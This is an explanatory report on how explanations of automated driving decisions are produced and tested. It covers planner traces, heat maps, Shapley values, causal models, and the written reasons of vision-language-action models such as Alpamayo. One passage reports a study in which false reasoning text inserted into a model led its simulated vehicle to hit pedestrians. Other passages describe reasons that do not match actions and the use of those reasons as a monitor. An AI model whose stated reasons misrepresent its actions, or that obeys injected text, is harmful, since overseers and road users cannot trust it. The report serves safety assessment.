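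A rule-based planner can also list each rule it checked. On this street, the list might show that the vehicle was within the speed limit and that the rule about pedestrians in the lane took effect at 0.9 seconds. If nobody wrote a rule about slowing for parked vans, the list has no entry for it, and an engineer has to notice the omission some other way.

Other planners simulate short sequences of manoeuvres, such as "continue, then brake", and keep the results as a small tree that people can read. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that these planners need a lot of computing power and depend on good predictions about other road users. They also need experts to define the manoeuvres in advance, which may become impractical as the driving gets more complicated.

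### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a camera image, with the brightest colours on the areas that most influenced the output. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes. Repeating this for every patch produces the map. The method works on any network, because the engineer needs only its inputs and outputs.

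At 0.6 seconds, an end-to-end network might request 20% of full braking. If covering the pedestrian lowers this to 18%, but covering the van's rear lights lowers it to 5%, the map will be brightest on the lights. This suggests that the network was braking mainly for the van, perhaps because it predicted that the van would pull out, and that the pedestrian had little effect.

Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, uses the many internal maps of an image-recognition network, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For each map, it calculates how much a small increase at each point would raise the chosen output, and uses the average over the map as a weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. This needs only one run forwards through the network and one backwards, so it is much faster than covering hundreds of patches.

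Engineers can produce attention maps for networks that contain an attention mechanism, which gives each piece of the input a weight as the network combines information. The weights add up to 1, and engineers can display them directly. If the pedestrian's part of the image received 0.02 and the van's received 0.3, the engineer has a possible cause to investigate. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention weights can look plausible without being faithful.

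All these maps show which parts of the image influenced the network, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch over a pedestrian could mean that the network detected a person, a shadow or a signpost.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a result among the features that contributed to it. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among its players, and a popular software package called SHAP applies them to machine learning. For a model with n features, the value for feature i is:

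φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty set, and the first bracket is the weight for each one. The result is the average change over all possible orders of adding the features.

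Take a model of the braking delay with two features, dim light and a van that partly hides the pedestrian:

| Features present | Braking delay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 seconds |
| Dim light only | 0.6 seconds |
| Van only | 0.7 seconds |
| Both | 1.0 seconds |

With two features, each weight is one half. Dim light adds 0.1 seconds on its own and 0.3 seconds if the van is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.2 seconds. The van adds 0.2 seconds on its own and 0.4 seconds if the light is already dim, so its value is 0.3 seconds. The two values add up to the whole extra delay of 0.5 seconds.

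The engineer would receive a ranked list with the van at 0.3 seconds and dim light at 0.2 seconds. This compact list doesn't show that the two features separately add only 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and that the other 0.2 seconds arises only when they occur together. A team that tested the vehicle in dim light without vans, and near vans in daylight, would miss that extra 0.2 seconds.

The values also depend on the baseline. If the engineer compared this event with other drives at dusk instead of drives in daylight, dim light would contribute nothing. Calculating the values can take a lot of computation, because 20 features have more than a million combinations. Software therefore usually estimates them or exploits the structure of a simpler model.

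That simpler model is often a surrogate, trained to imitate the original. In a study reviewed by Kuznietsov and colleagues, Ponn and colleagues trained a surrogate to predict a camera detector's score from facts about the surroundings, then calculated Shapley values for the surrogate. These values describe the original detector only as well as the surrogate imitates it.

### Counterfactual explanations

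A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision. The engineer specifies the desired outcome, such as earlier braking, and software searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. With the planner costs above, the engineer can work out by hand that the planner would choose braking once the predicted chance of the pedestrian entering the lane exceeded 6/40, or 15%. If the prediction at 0.6 seconds had been above 15% instead of 10%, the vehicle would have braked 0.3 seconds earlier. It would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 23 mph.

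The engineer can also ask what would have happened at a lower speed. If the ADS had slowed to 20 mph for the van and then braked just as late, it would have stopped after about 14.7 metres, just short of the pedestrian. This counterfactual points to the decision that mattered most, not slowing for the van, which the log of the last second does not show.

An end-to-end network takes an image as input, which is harder to change convincingly. Zemni and colleagues, also covered in the review, trained an image generator that makes slight changes to individual objects in a scene. An engineer could use it to lighten the pedestrian's coat and see whether the network brakes sooner. Gyevnar and colleagues developed a different method, CEMA, which simulates many alternative versions of a scene and looks for the factors that affected the vehicle's plan. They evaluated its explanations with more than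 200 people, using human-written explanations for comparison.

Most events have many valid counterfactuals. The vehicle would also have braked sooner if the van had parked elsewhere or the street lamp had been brighter, and there would have been no collision if the pedestrian had waited at the kerb. Someone has to choose which to report, and a developer may prefer the one about the pedestrian because it shifts blame away from the vehicle.

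### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a diagram of what causes what and an equation for each effect. Engineers draw the diagram from their knowledge of the system or use software to infer it from data. For the late braking, arrows would run from dim light and the van to the braking delay, and from the delay and the vehicle's speed to the speed at impact. If L is 1 in dim light and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 when a van hides the pedestrian, the equation for the delay in the Shapley example is:

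delay = 0.5 + 0.1L + 0.2H + 0.2LH

To explain the event, the engineer sets L to 0, leaves everything else as it was and follows the arrows. The delay falls from 1.0 to 0.7 seconds and the impact speed from about 28 to 23 mph. The result is a chain of causes with the size of each effect, and the engineer can see that the two conditions reinforce each other.

Such a model is most useful when two causes tend to occur together. Suppose that the fleet's logs show these rates of late braking:

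| | Pedestrian in plain view | Pedestrian behind a van |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1% | 5% |
| Dusk | 2% | 12% |

Deliveries peak in the late afternoon, so 60% of pedestrians at dusk emerge from behind vans, compared with 20% in daylight. The overall rates are 8% at dusk and 1.8% in daylight, a difference of 6.2 percentage points. If 40% of pedestrians emerged from behind vans at both times, the rates would be 6% and 2.6%, so dim light accounts for only 3.4 of the 6.2 points and the vans account for the rest. This calculation is right only if the diagram is complete. It would be wrong if, for example, pedestrians also walked faster at dusk and the diagram omitted this.

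Priyadershi and colleagues tried this method on 1,996 real driving clips, which they altered with seven disturbances such as fog. Their software inferred diagrams with about seven arrows on average. In these diagrams, paths led from brightness, darkness and image noise to changes in the planned route, but fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors never appeared. A missing arrow can mean that the effect is weak or that the software failed to find it.

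### Alpamayo and its written reasons

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with a written reason. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is a well-documented example. The first version, as *Alpamayo-R1* describes it, works in four steps:

1. The model receives camera images and the vehicle's own movements from the past 2 seconds, and optionally a navigation instruction.
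2. Its language component writes a short "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to the factors behind it.
3. A second component, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into a path for about the next 6 seconds.
4. Conventional control software follows the path.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful NVIDIA graphics card, and writing the reason takes 70 of them. At 30 mph the vehicle travels about 0.9 metres in those 70 milliseconds, so writing the reason slightly lengthens the stopping distance.

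The written reason comes before the path but is only one of the things that influence it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can access the language component's entire stored state, which covers the images, the vehicle's movements and the instructions as well as the written reason. The path can therefore depend on something in the images that the written reason doesn't mention.

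NVIDIA used 700,000 labelled video segments to teach the model to write reasons. For an event such as yielding to a pedestrian, the labeller finds the moment half a second before the vehicle responds. The labeller lists what might have influenced the decision, using only the 2 seconds of video before that moment. The labeller then watches the next 6 seconds, identifies the decision from a fixed list and writes a reason that uses only the factors already listed, so that it cannot cite something that had not happened yet. AI models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data, and people checked roughly a tenth.

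The model writes its reasons before it acts, but it learned to do so from reasons that others reconstructed from recordings. The labelling scheme's fixed list of decisions includes yielding to a pedestrian and adjusting speed for bends or bumps, but not slowing down because a van hides part of the road, as on the street at dusk. Human labellers also remove clips of unsafe or illegal driving, so the model probably sees few explanations of bad decisions.

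If an Alpamayo model braked late, its trace at 0.2 seconds might be "Keep speed because the lane ahead is clear." By 0.9 seconds it might be "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian entering the lane from behind the parked van." Both traces would reasonably describe what the vehicle was doing, but neither would explain the delay. An engineer would have to compare the whole series of traces with the video to find that the pedestrian was already visible when the model output "the lane ahead is clear."

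### Training the reasons to match the driving

In early training, the model sometimes produced explanations with made-up causes or planned paths that did not match its text. In one example, the text said that the vehicle should stop and then move off, but the planned path ended halfway through the junction. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours the ones with higher scores. Another AI model scored each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled reason. Software gave a second score by translating the path into simple actions, such as slowing or steering left, and checking whether the text described the same actions.

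| Training | Grade for the reason (out of 5) | Agreement between reason and path (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Plus the reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

Rewarding only good reasons improved the reasons given in the text but made the text a less accurate description of the driving. A grader who read only the text would have missed this. Rewarding agreement between the text and the vehicle's path corrected the problem, although the two can agree without one having produced the other.

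NVIDIA added reasons mainly to improve driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the version with reasons left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version that produced only paths. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. Driving well in simulation does not require a large reasoning model. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) presents a small camera-only network that scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. KE:SAI also notes that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's trained network but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. An outside assessor can therefore run the model on new scenes but cannot check its training data, for example to see how many pedestrians at dusk it contains.

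A smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes reasons only when needed, which saves the vehicle's limited computing power during routine driving. But the model may classify approaching a parked van at 30 mph as routine. The log could then contain a reason for braking but none for the earlier failure to slow down.

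### Wayve's language models

Wayve has tried two ways of connecting language to driving. One, LINGO-1, introduced in September 2023, commented on driving and answered questions about it without controlling the vehicle. Wayve trained it partly on expert drivers' descriptions of what they were doing as they drove. Those drivers had access to their own intentions, whereas Alpamayo's labellers had no access to the intentions behind the driving they labelled, though people can be wrong about why they acted.

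LINGO-2, from April 2024, produces both a path and a commentary, and Wayve tested it on public roads. Because one model generates both, the commentary is more closely connected to the driving than LINGO-1's was. Users can also give LINGO-2 instructions in words, such as "pull over", and see whether the path changes.

Asked why the vehicle braked late, a separate commentary model like LINGO-1 might answer that a van had hidden a pedestrian. That could be a sensible description of the video even if the driving network had a clear view of the pedestrian and failed to react, which the commentary model could not detect. A model that both drives and comments can make the same mistake, but engineers can then look for the cause in a single network.

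### Reasons before the action and reasons afterwards

Planner costs exist before the vehicle acts, because the planner uses them to choose what the vehicle does. Alpamayo's written reasons also come before the action. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the model has a standing instruction to output its reasoning and then its path. Engineers usually produce saliency maps, Shapley values, counterfactuals and causal models after the vehicle has acted, using recordings and further runs of the software.

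An explanation generated before the vehicle acts can help prevent a crash. If the explanation calls for a stop but the planned path continues at 30 mph, a monitor could reject the path and make the vehicle brake instead. The monitor has little time to do this, and it does not catch cases where the explanation and the path are wrong in the same way.

Engineers explaining a decision afterwards have hours to analyse it, while the vehicle had milliseconds to make it. They can rerun the same second a thousand times, varying the pedestrian's coat and the lighting, and they know what the pedestrian did next. Knowing the outcome can improve an explanation, but it can also distort it. An engineer who knows that the pedestrian stepped out may call the danger obvious, although the evidence available at 0.6 seconds may have justified predicting only a 10% chance of it.

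The order of events does not always determine the kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues, also covered in the review, trained one network to control a car and a second to write explanations of its actions. They trained both to attend to the same parts of the image, so the text has some connection to the control network, but it is still the second network's description of what the first one did.

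### Which methods researchers have used

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and sorted the papers into five groups. The largest, with about 35 papers, covers what they call auxiliary explanations, by-products such as heat maps, attention weights and intermediate outputs. About 22 papers describe systems that people can understand directly, such as planners that use decision trees. The rest use readable models to imitate a network, monitor it or generate test scenarios.

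The choice of explanation method depends heavily on the system's architecture. Almost all the papers on end-to-end systems use auxiliary explanations, and none describes an end-to-end system that people can understand directly. Cameras receive far more attention than lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, even though many vehicles depend on both. An engineer whose vehicle missed a pedestrian because of sparse lidar data would find few tested methods for explaining the failure.

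SHAP appears in only three entries in the review's tables, while attention and heat maps appear in dozens. Priyadershi and colleagues nevertheless cite the review as showing that SHAP is the most common method. They also report that structural causal models appear in neither the review nor a second survey of the field.

The review found few papers on generative models, but suggested that models combining vision, language and control might one day be able to explain their own decisions. Alpamayo and LINGO-2 are attempts at this. Their explanations are much easier to read than a heat map, which also makes them easier to accept without checking.

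### Who needs which explanation

People ask about a late stop for different reasons, and an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another:

| Person | Question about the late braking | Most useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which part should we change? | Planner trace, followed by heat maps or counterfactuals for the part that failed |
| Assessor | Does this reveal a weakness that the safety case omits? | Causal model or Shapley values over many similar events |
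| Investigator | What did the ADS detect and choose, and when? | Time-stamped traces, with counterfactuals about speed |
| Passenger | Why did we brake so hard, and is it safe to continue? | One accurate sentence in plain language |

*Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what investigators need with a crash at a junction without signals. A driverless car and another car both turn left and collide, with no witnesses. If the driverless car had stored an explanation with each action, investigators could use these records to work out which car made the wrong move. In practice they would also need the raw sensor data, because the stored explanations come from one of the cars involved.

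An assessor needs explanations of many events, because the apparent cause of one late stop may be a coincidence. If vans and dim light together explain the delay in 40 of 50 late stops, the assessor can ask why the developer's hazard analysis does not cover that combination. Explanations can contribute most to a safety case in this way, by providing defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims.

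People outside the vehicle may also want explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows a vehicle explaining its current action to bystanders. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb could benefit from a sign that the vehicle is stopping for them, but someone behind a van at dusk would see the sign too late for it to help.

Researchers have rarely checked whether any of these people understand the explanations. The tables in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues list user studies in only seven papers, none of which is about heat maps or other auxiliary explanations. One study found that letting students and experts explore a decision tree on screen was more effective than giving them written explanations.

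In another evaluation, people found explanations that pointed to whole objects more persuasive than those that highlighted pixels, and adding text increased their trust. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that that system's explanations did not necessarily correspond to its decisions. A passenger who hears "I braked for the pedestrian" after a late stop may therefore feel reassured by a vehicle that should be out of service.

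## Testing whether an explanation is true and usable as evidence

Someone has to test an explanation before an assessor can rely on it as evidence. Suppose the ADS brakes late for a pedestrian at dusk, and the developer explains that dim light and a parked van caused the delay. The explanation needs the right form for the claim it supports, so a claim about causes needs more than a list of what was present. It also has to be faithful, which here means that the light and the van did cause the delay. To support an argument about the whole fleet, it must also hold for other vans and other pedestrians. "The van added 0.3 seconds" has the right form for a claim about causes even if it is false, and it can be true of one evening without being true of the next.

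### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. For late braking, they might be:

- Association: are late stops more common at dusk than in daylight?
- Intervention: if the city fitted brighter street lamps and changed nothing else, how many late stops would disappear?
- Counterfactual: would this vehicle, on this evening, have braked in time if the street had been brightly lit?

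Fleet logs show associations directly, but an association can mislead about causes. In the invented fleet, dim light accounted for little more than half of the extra late stops at dusk and parked vans for the rest, so new lamps would prevent fewer late stops than the association suggests.

Engineers need an experiment or a reliable model of what causes what to answer the question about intervention. The counterfactual question is harder because nobody can repeat the evening. Engineers can brighten the recording and rerun the software on it to find out what the software would have done, but not whether the pedestrian would have stepped out on a brighter street.

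### Nineteen criteria for the form of an explanation

Priyadershi and colleagues used these levels to compare what safety standards require with what explanation methods produce. They searched ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS guidance for passages that call for explanatory evidence and turned those passages into 19 criteria. The criteria cover seven stages of a vehicle's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, monitoring on the road and incident investigation.

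To meet the criteria for hazard identification, the output must contain a directed chain from a condition to the hazardous behaviour, give the size of the effect, separate that effect from other factors that tend to occur with it, and list the conditions that trigger the hazard.

A method scores 2 on a criterion if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it cannot. The score does not depend on how well anyone has applied the method. On the directed chain criterion, a structural causal model scores 2 because its diagram consists of arrows. A counterfactual scores 1 because it shows only one path at a time, and a Shapley ranking scores 0 because a list has no arrows.

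Over the four criteria, structural causal models score 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is 62.5% of the maximum score, and Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage requires causal methods if the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages, and at one of them, model development, a driving model's written reasons score higher.

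| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The choice of 30% matters little, since the same three stages qualify at any threshold up to 50%. They also stay above 30% if a critic lowers any single score by one step.

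How the standards are read matters much more. When a standard calls for cause and effect, Priyadershi and colleagues interpret this in Pearl's sense, not the ordinary engineering sense of a well-reasoned account. They acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. An assessor might accept an engineer's written analysis of how a dark coat leads to a missed detection, and would then not need a structural causal model.

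The judgement on Shapley values is also a little harsh. Rerunning a scene in simulation with and without the van is an intervention, so Shapley values calculated from those runs divide up real effects. But the result is still only a list of contributions, which does not show that the dim light caused a missed detection, which then delayed the planner.

Priyadershi and colleagues scored the methods themselves, and they propose that outside raters repeat the scoring. They all work for NVIDIA, but the scores do not obviously favour the company. Its own Alpamayo models produce the kind of written reasons that failed seven criteria.

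### The right form with the wrong content

An explanation can have a suitable form and still be wrong. The pilot on 1,996 driving clips could test for this because the researchers had added the disturbances themselves and so knew the true cause. When they compared the clean clips with the disturbed ones, they found that all seven disturbances affected the planned path. The causal diagrams showed only three of these effects, and a looser statistical threshold added only fog. The missing arrows therefore reflected a weakness in the software that drew the diagrams. Rain was among the missing causes, so a hazard analysis based on these diagrams would have left it out.

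The researchers also tried to use software to identify a disturbance from its effects. The software was right 30.4% of the time, which is no better than always naming the most common disturbance, which would have been right 30.8% of the time.

One failure shows how several methods can miss the same cause. The vehicle was approaching a stop signal at low speed when the researchers brightened the images. The planned path shifted by 32.4 metres on their measure, more than twice the 14.8-metre threshold for the worst quarter of cases. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth among the possible causes, and four of its top five concerned the shape of the path. The causal model's warning signal identified a symptom further along the causal chain. The driving model's written reason did not change, but this is limited evidence because the researchers had picked the case from failures in which the reason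 stayed the same.

Less rigorous methods can still help an engineer decide where to look, as long as nobody presents their results as proof. SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five in 52.9% of comparable silent failures, so an engineer who checked those five would find the cause about half the time.

The pilot shows that an assessor should ask how the developer checked the arrows in a causal diagram. It covered one driving model and applied only three of the six methods, so it cannot show how well causal diagrams would work elsewhere.

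### Comparing stated reasons with actions

Researchers tested the faithfulness of heat maps well before driving models began to write out reasons. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published "sanity checks" in which they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and drew the heat maps again. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned, and probably traces the edges in the image. Some popular methods failed, while Grad-CAM passed. Passing means only that the map depends on what the network learned, not that it identifies the cause of a decision.

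The easiest way to test a written reason is to check whether the vehicle's behaviour matches it. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistency scores of 62% and 67% for two models trained only on labelled examples. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plans a path. An AI judge made five pairwise comparisons, checking, for example, whether the description fits the camera image and whether the path fits the justification.

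On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a version trained by imitation was consistent throughout in 27.7% of cases. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, and adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, which still left some inconsistency in more than a third of scenes. The reward also made the planned path slightly less accurate, increasing its average error from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

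Foutter and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a model could choose its path from the images alone and separately write a reason that happens to match the path.

### Changing the reason

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affects its planned path by changing the reason and keeping everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, replaced the text, and had the model plan a path from the new text and the original images. For example, they changed a reason for nudging left into one for nudging right.

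Any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. They then expressed the result as a share of how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. For the three models they ran on NVIDIA's recordings of real driving, the figures work out as follows:

| Model | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path went to the stated side |
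|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA usually went to the side it had named, so its reasons describe the driving well, but their meaning does little to control it. Deleting the reason moved the path much more than reversing the decision did, so the path seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on what the text means.

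Alpamayo-1.5 shows almost the opposite pattern. A false reason changed its path, while deleting the reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The images apparently give the model what it needs, but the text can still mislead it. Its path ended on the stated side in fewer than half of the scenes, which is about what chance would produce. The measure may explain part of this low score, since a vehicle that nudges left on a road bending right will still end up to the right. But the same problem affected AutoVLA's score, which was far higher.

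Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests at Uber in a driving simulator. They took a reason that had made a model called ORION brake and inserted it repeatedly on an empty road, which shortened the distance the model planned to cover in 3 seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The meaning of ORION's reasons evidently did not control its driving, yet in most scenarios they matched its actions better than the Alpamayo models' reasons matched theirs, so a check of consistency alone would have ranked the models the wrong way round.

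Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason about a nonexistent car, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. They then placed obstacles on the road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car every time. Without the false text, it had stopped for every obstacle.

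Nguyen and colleagues describe this influence as strong, whereas Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, even though both found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning. They used different standards of comparison, and blanking out every camera is a very severe one. Nguyen and colleagues also ran their tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator whose images Alpamayo had never trained on. This probably made the model rely more on the text, so they treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

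Earlier research had found hardly any link between a model's written reasoning and its planning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the vehicle's own motion and route lowered them sharply. Because the models were trained separately, the experiment shows that reasoning added little to their performance, but it does not show whether a given model's plans depend on the reasons it writes.

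A faithful explanation can still create a safety risk. If the text controls the path, a mistaken "the lane ahead is clear" can cause a collision. Text that does not control the path avoids this risk, but an investigator cannot use it to find out why the vehicle braked late. Another option is to keep the reasoning outside the planner. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a separate language model fills in a fact sheet about the scene, so that researchers can test whether those facts change the planned path. The benefit depended on where and how the researchers applied the facts.

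### Changing the scene

Engineers can also alter the camera images and check whether the model's stated reason and its path both change. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the models were not inventing what they cited. But the new path did not always match the new reason.

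Foutter and colleagues did the reverse and added hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire in the road, to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 gave a suitable reason in 16.9% of them and planned a suitable path in 15.4%, but the reason and path together formed a proper response in only 4.6%. The model trained for consistency reached 7.6%, a difference of only about two scenes. An AI model both drew the hazards and judged the responses, so the results are better evidence of how these models handle strange images than of how they would drive on a real street.

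*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects matter. A model must distinguish, for instance, between a green light that lets the vehicle proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only after stepping into the road, and a parked car that has no influence. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no better at planning paths. A developer would therefore need separate evidence to show that a model understands causes and that it drives well.

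### Reasons as an alarm in bad conditions

An unfaithful explanation may still be useful as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this by running Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recordings and on eight disturbed versions of each: four with different levels of image noise, one darker, one brighter and two with fog. They kept the random numbers the same so that only the images differed, and counted a reason as changed if any word differed.

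The reason changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. The paper's formula combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path into one distance, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a changed reason as an alarm and any shift of more than 5 metres as unsafe:

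| Disturbance | Unsafe shifts that raised the alarm | Other cases that raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slight image noise | 79% | 4% |
| Images at 40% of normal brightness | 64% | 13% |
| Severe image noise | 63% | 27% |
| All eight disturbances | 65% | 10% |

The alarm worked best when conditions were only slightly worse than normal. In the darkened images, which most resemble a street at dusk, it missed more than a third of the large shifts. The wording of the model's reasons was no use as a warning either, because claims that the lane was clear were worded just as confidently when the images were poor. "Unsafe" is also an imprecise label here, since a shift of 5 metres on this measure is only about 0.6 metres at each point.

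A vehicle on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because it has no undisturbed image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching instead for sudden changes in the reason from one moment to the next. They also point out that the link between the text and the path is a correlation. Poor images may disrupt each separately, so the result supports using reasons as a monitor more than it supports believing them.

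### How wrong explanations affect passengers

Passengers cannot run any of these tests, but they can compare an explanation with what they see out of the window. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives with three versions of the explanation. The driving was always good and was identical in all three. When the vehicle braked for a pedestrian, the correct version said so. The second gave the right action but the wrong reason, saying that the vehicle was braking for a cyclist. The third got both wrong, saying that the vehicle was merging right.

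| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the vehicle (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the vehicle instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People thought less of the driving when the explanation was wrong, although the driving had not changed. Their confidence fell further if the action the explanation wrongly described would have caused an accident had the vehicle carried it out. This is reasonable, since passengers could suspect that a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will make other errors. A company could therefore damage trust in a safe vehicle by adding a poor explanation system.

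The participants were mostly young, averaging 24 years old, and watched short videos at no risk to themselves. They could also see the errors. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study, on a different kind of AI system, in which people without expertise tended to believe wrong explanations because they did not notice the mistakes. A passenger who never saw the pedestrian behind the van would be in the same position.

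Vague explanations might avoid the penalty altogether. "Braking for a hazard" is true whether the hazard is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a shadow, so a passenger has no error to notice. Kaufman and colleagues did not test this, but they describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers drove more safely when told both what the car was doing and why, yet preferred to hear only why. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanations keep them safe, and passenger trust is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

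### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification, recruited through their own professional networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Several experts had successfully used explainable AI (XAI) methods to find errors and biases, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. Many chose SHAP because it was easy to use, even though they knew of doubts about its reliability.

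They disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some saw little role for them, either because regulators can set performance thresholds or because the methods are not robust enough for complicated systems. Others, especially those who had used explanations to find faults, wanted them included as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and mathematical proof. Nobody's experience suggested that explanations alone would be sufficient evidence, and almost everyone doubted that explainability could be measured without studying users.

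Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct. A brake-test report is normally false only if somebody made a mistake or lied, but an explanation method can give a false account of a decision even when everyone has followed the procedure honestly. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible at present, or certifiers have to learn enough about the methods to check them. Few auditors who now review safety cases will have that expertise.

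### From single decisions to general safety

The sceptical experts have a strong argument. An explanation covers one decision, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how many decisions were made and having a fair sample of them. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian hidden behind a van at dusk. If a developer picks 1,000 encounters at random and explains every decision perfectly, there is a 90% chance that none of them involves a pedestrian hidden in this way. The sample would be weaker still if the developer chose which decisions to explain.

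Explanations can find faults that tests miss. Suppose a company tests its ADS on 500 scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a delivery van, and the vehicle stops every time. By chance, every van in the test set has its rear lights on. A heat map then shows that covering the lights reduces braking far more than covering the pedestrian does. An engineer switches the lights off in simulation, and the vehicle no longer stops. Testing more scenes with the lights on would not have exposed this fault, however many the company ran.

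Both arguments are right, because they concern different uses of explanations. An unfaithful explanation does little harm when an engineer is looking for faults. If the heat map had been wrong about the lights, the vehicle would still have stopped with them off, and the engineer would have wasted an afternoon. But if the company had used a heat map centred on the pedestrian as proof that the vehicle brakes for people, an error in the map would have hidden the danger. An assessor can therefore accept quite rough explanations as reasons to doubt a safety claim, but should demand much stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful before accepting it in support of one.

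Explanations might also help engineers generalise from tests. One expert whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed pointed out that testers of ordinary software try one example from each group of similar inputs and assume that the software handles the rest the same way (the uniformity hypothesis). With a neural network, nobody knows which inputs count as similar. If a faithful causal model showed that only light and hidden views affect the braking delay, testers could cover the four combinations of these conditions and ignore the colour of the van.

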